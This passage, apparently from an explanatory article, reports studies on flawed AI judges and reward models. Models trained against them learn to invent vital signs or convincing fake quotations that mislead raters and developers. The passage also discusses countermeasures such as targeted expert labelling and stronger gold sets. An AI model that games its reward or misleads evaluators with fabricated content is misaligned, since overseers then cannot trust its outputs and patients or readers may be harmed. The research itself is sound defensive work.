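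The researchers then chose answers that a model trained against the flawed judge would be likely to give, with extra weight on the model's less probable answers. With the same number of labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%. In a second experiment, on writing up medical consultations, they revised the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes. When those eight were typical notes, 19.8% of the notes written after training contained at least three invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the researchers had targeted the eight.

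A preference team could use this idea by generating many answers to each prompt and sending the ones the current reward model scores highest to experts. Their review would show the team which faults training is about to reward. The method has not been tested with human raters, and Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the corrective labels are right. Their trivia questions had known answers, and their medical experiment used a stronger AI model in place of physicians.

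Refreshing the gold set can do harm if the experts also find the invented quotation convincing and mark that answer as the better one. Raters who reject it then fail a gold question, and other raters learn from the feedback to trust quotations. If the share of raters who prefer the invented quotation rises from 60% to 80%, the same model training produces it in 98% of answers instead of 30%. This happens even though the gold set is fully up to date and raters' scores on it have improved.

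Wen and colleagues argue that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way, although they did not test this. They could measure their evaluators' mistakes only because their answer keys came from a slower process. Several readers with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each program was checked against an average of 34 tests, while evaluators typically wrote two or three. Experts who write gold questions need a similar advantage over raters, such as more time, access to the original source or a program they can run.
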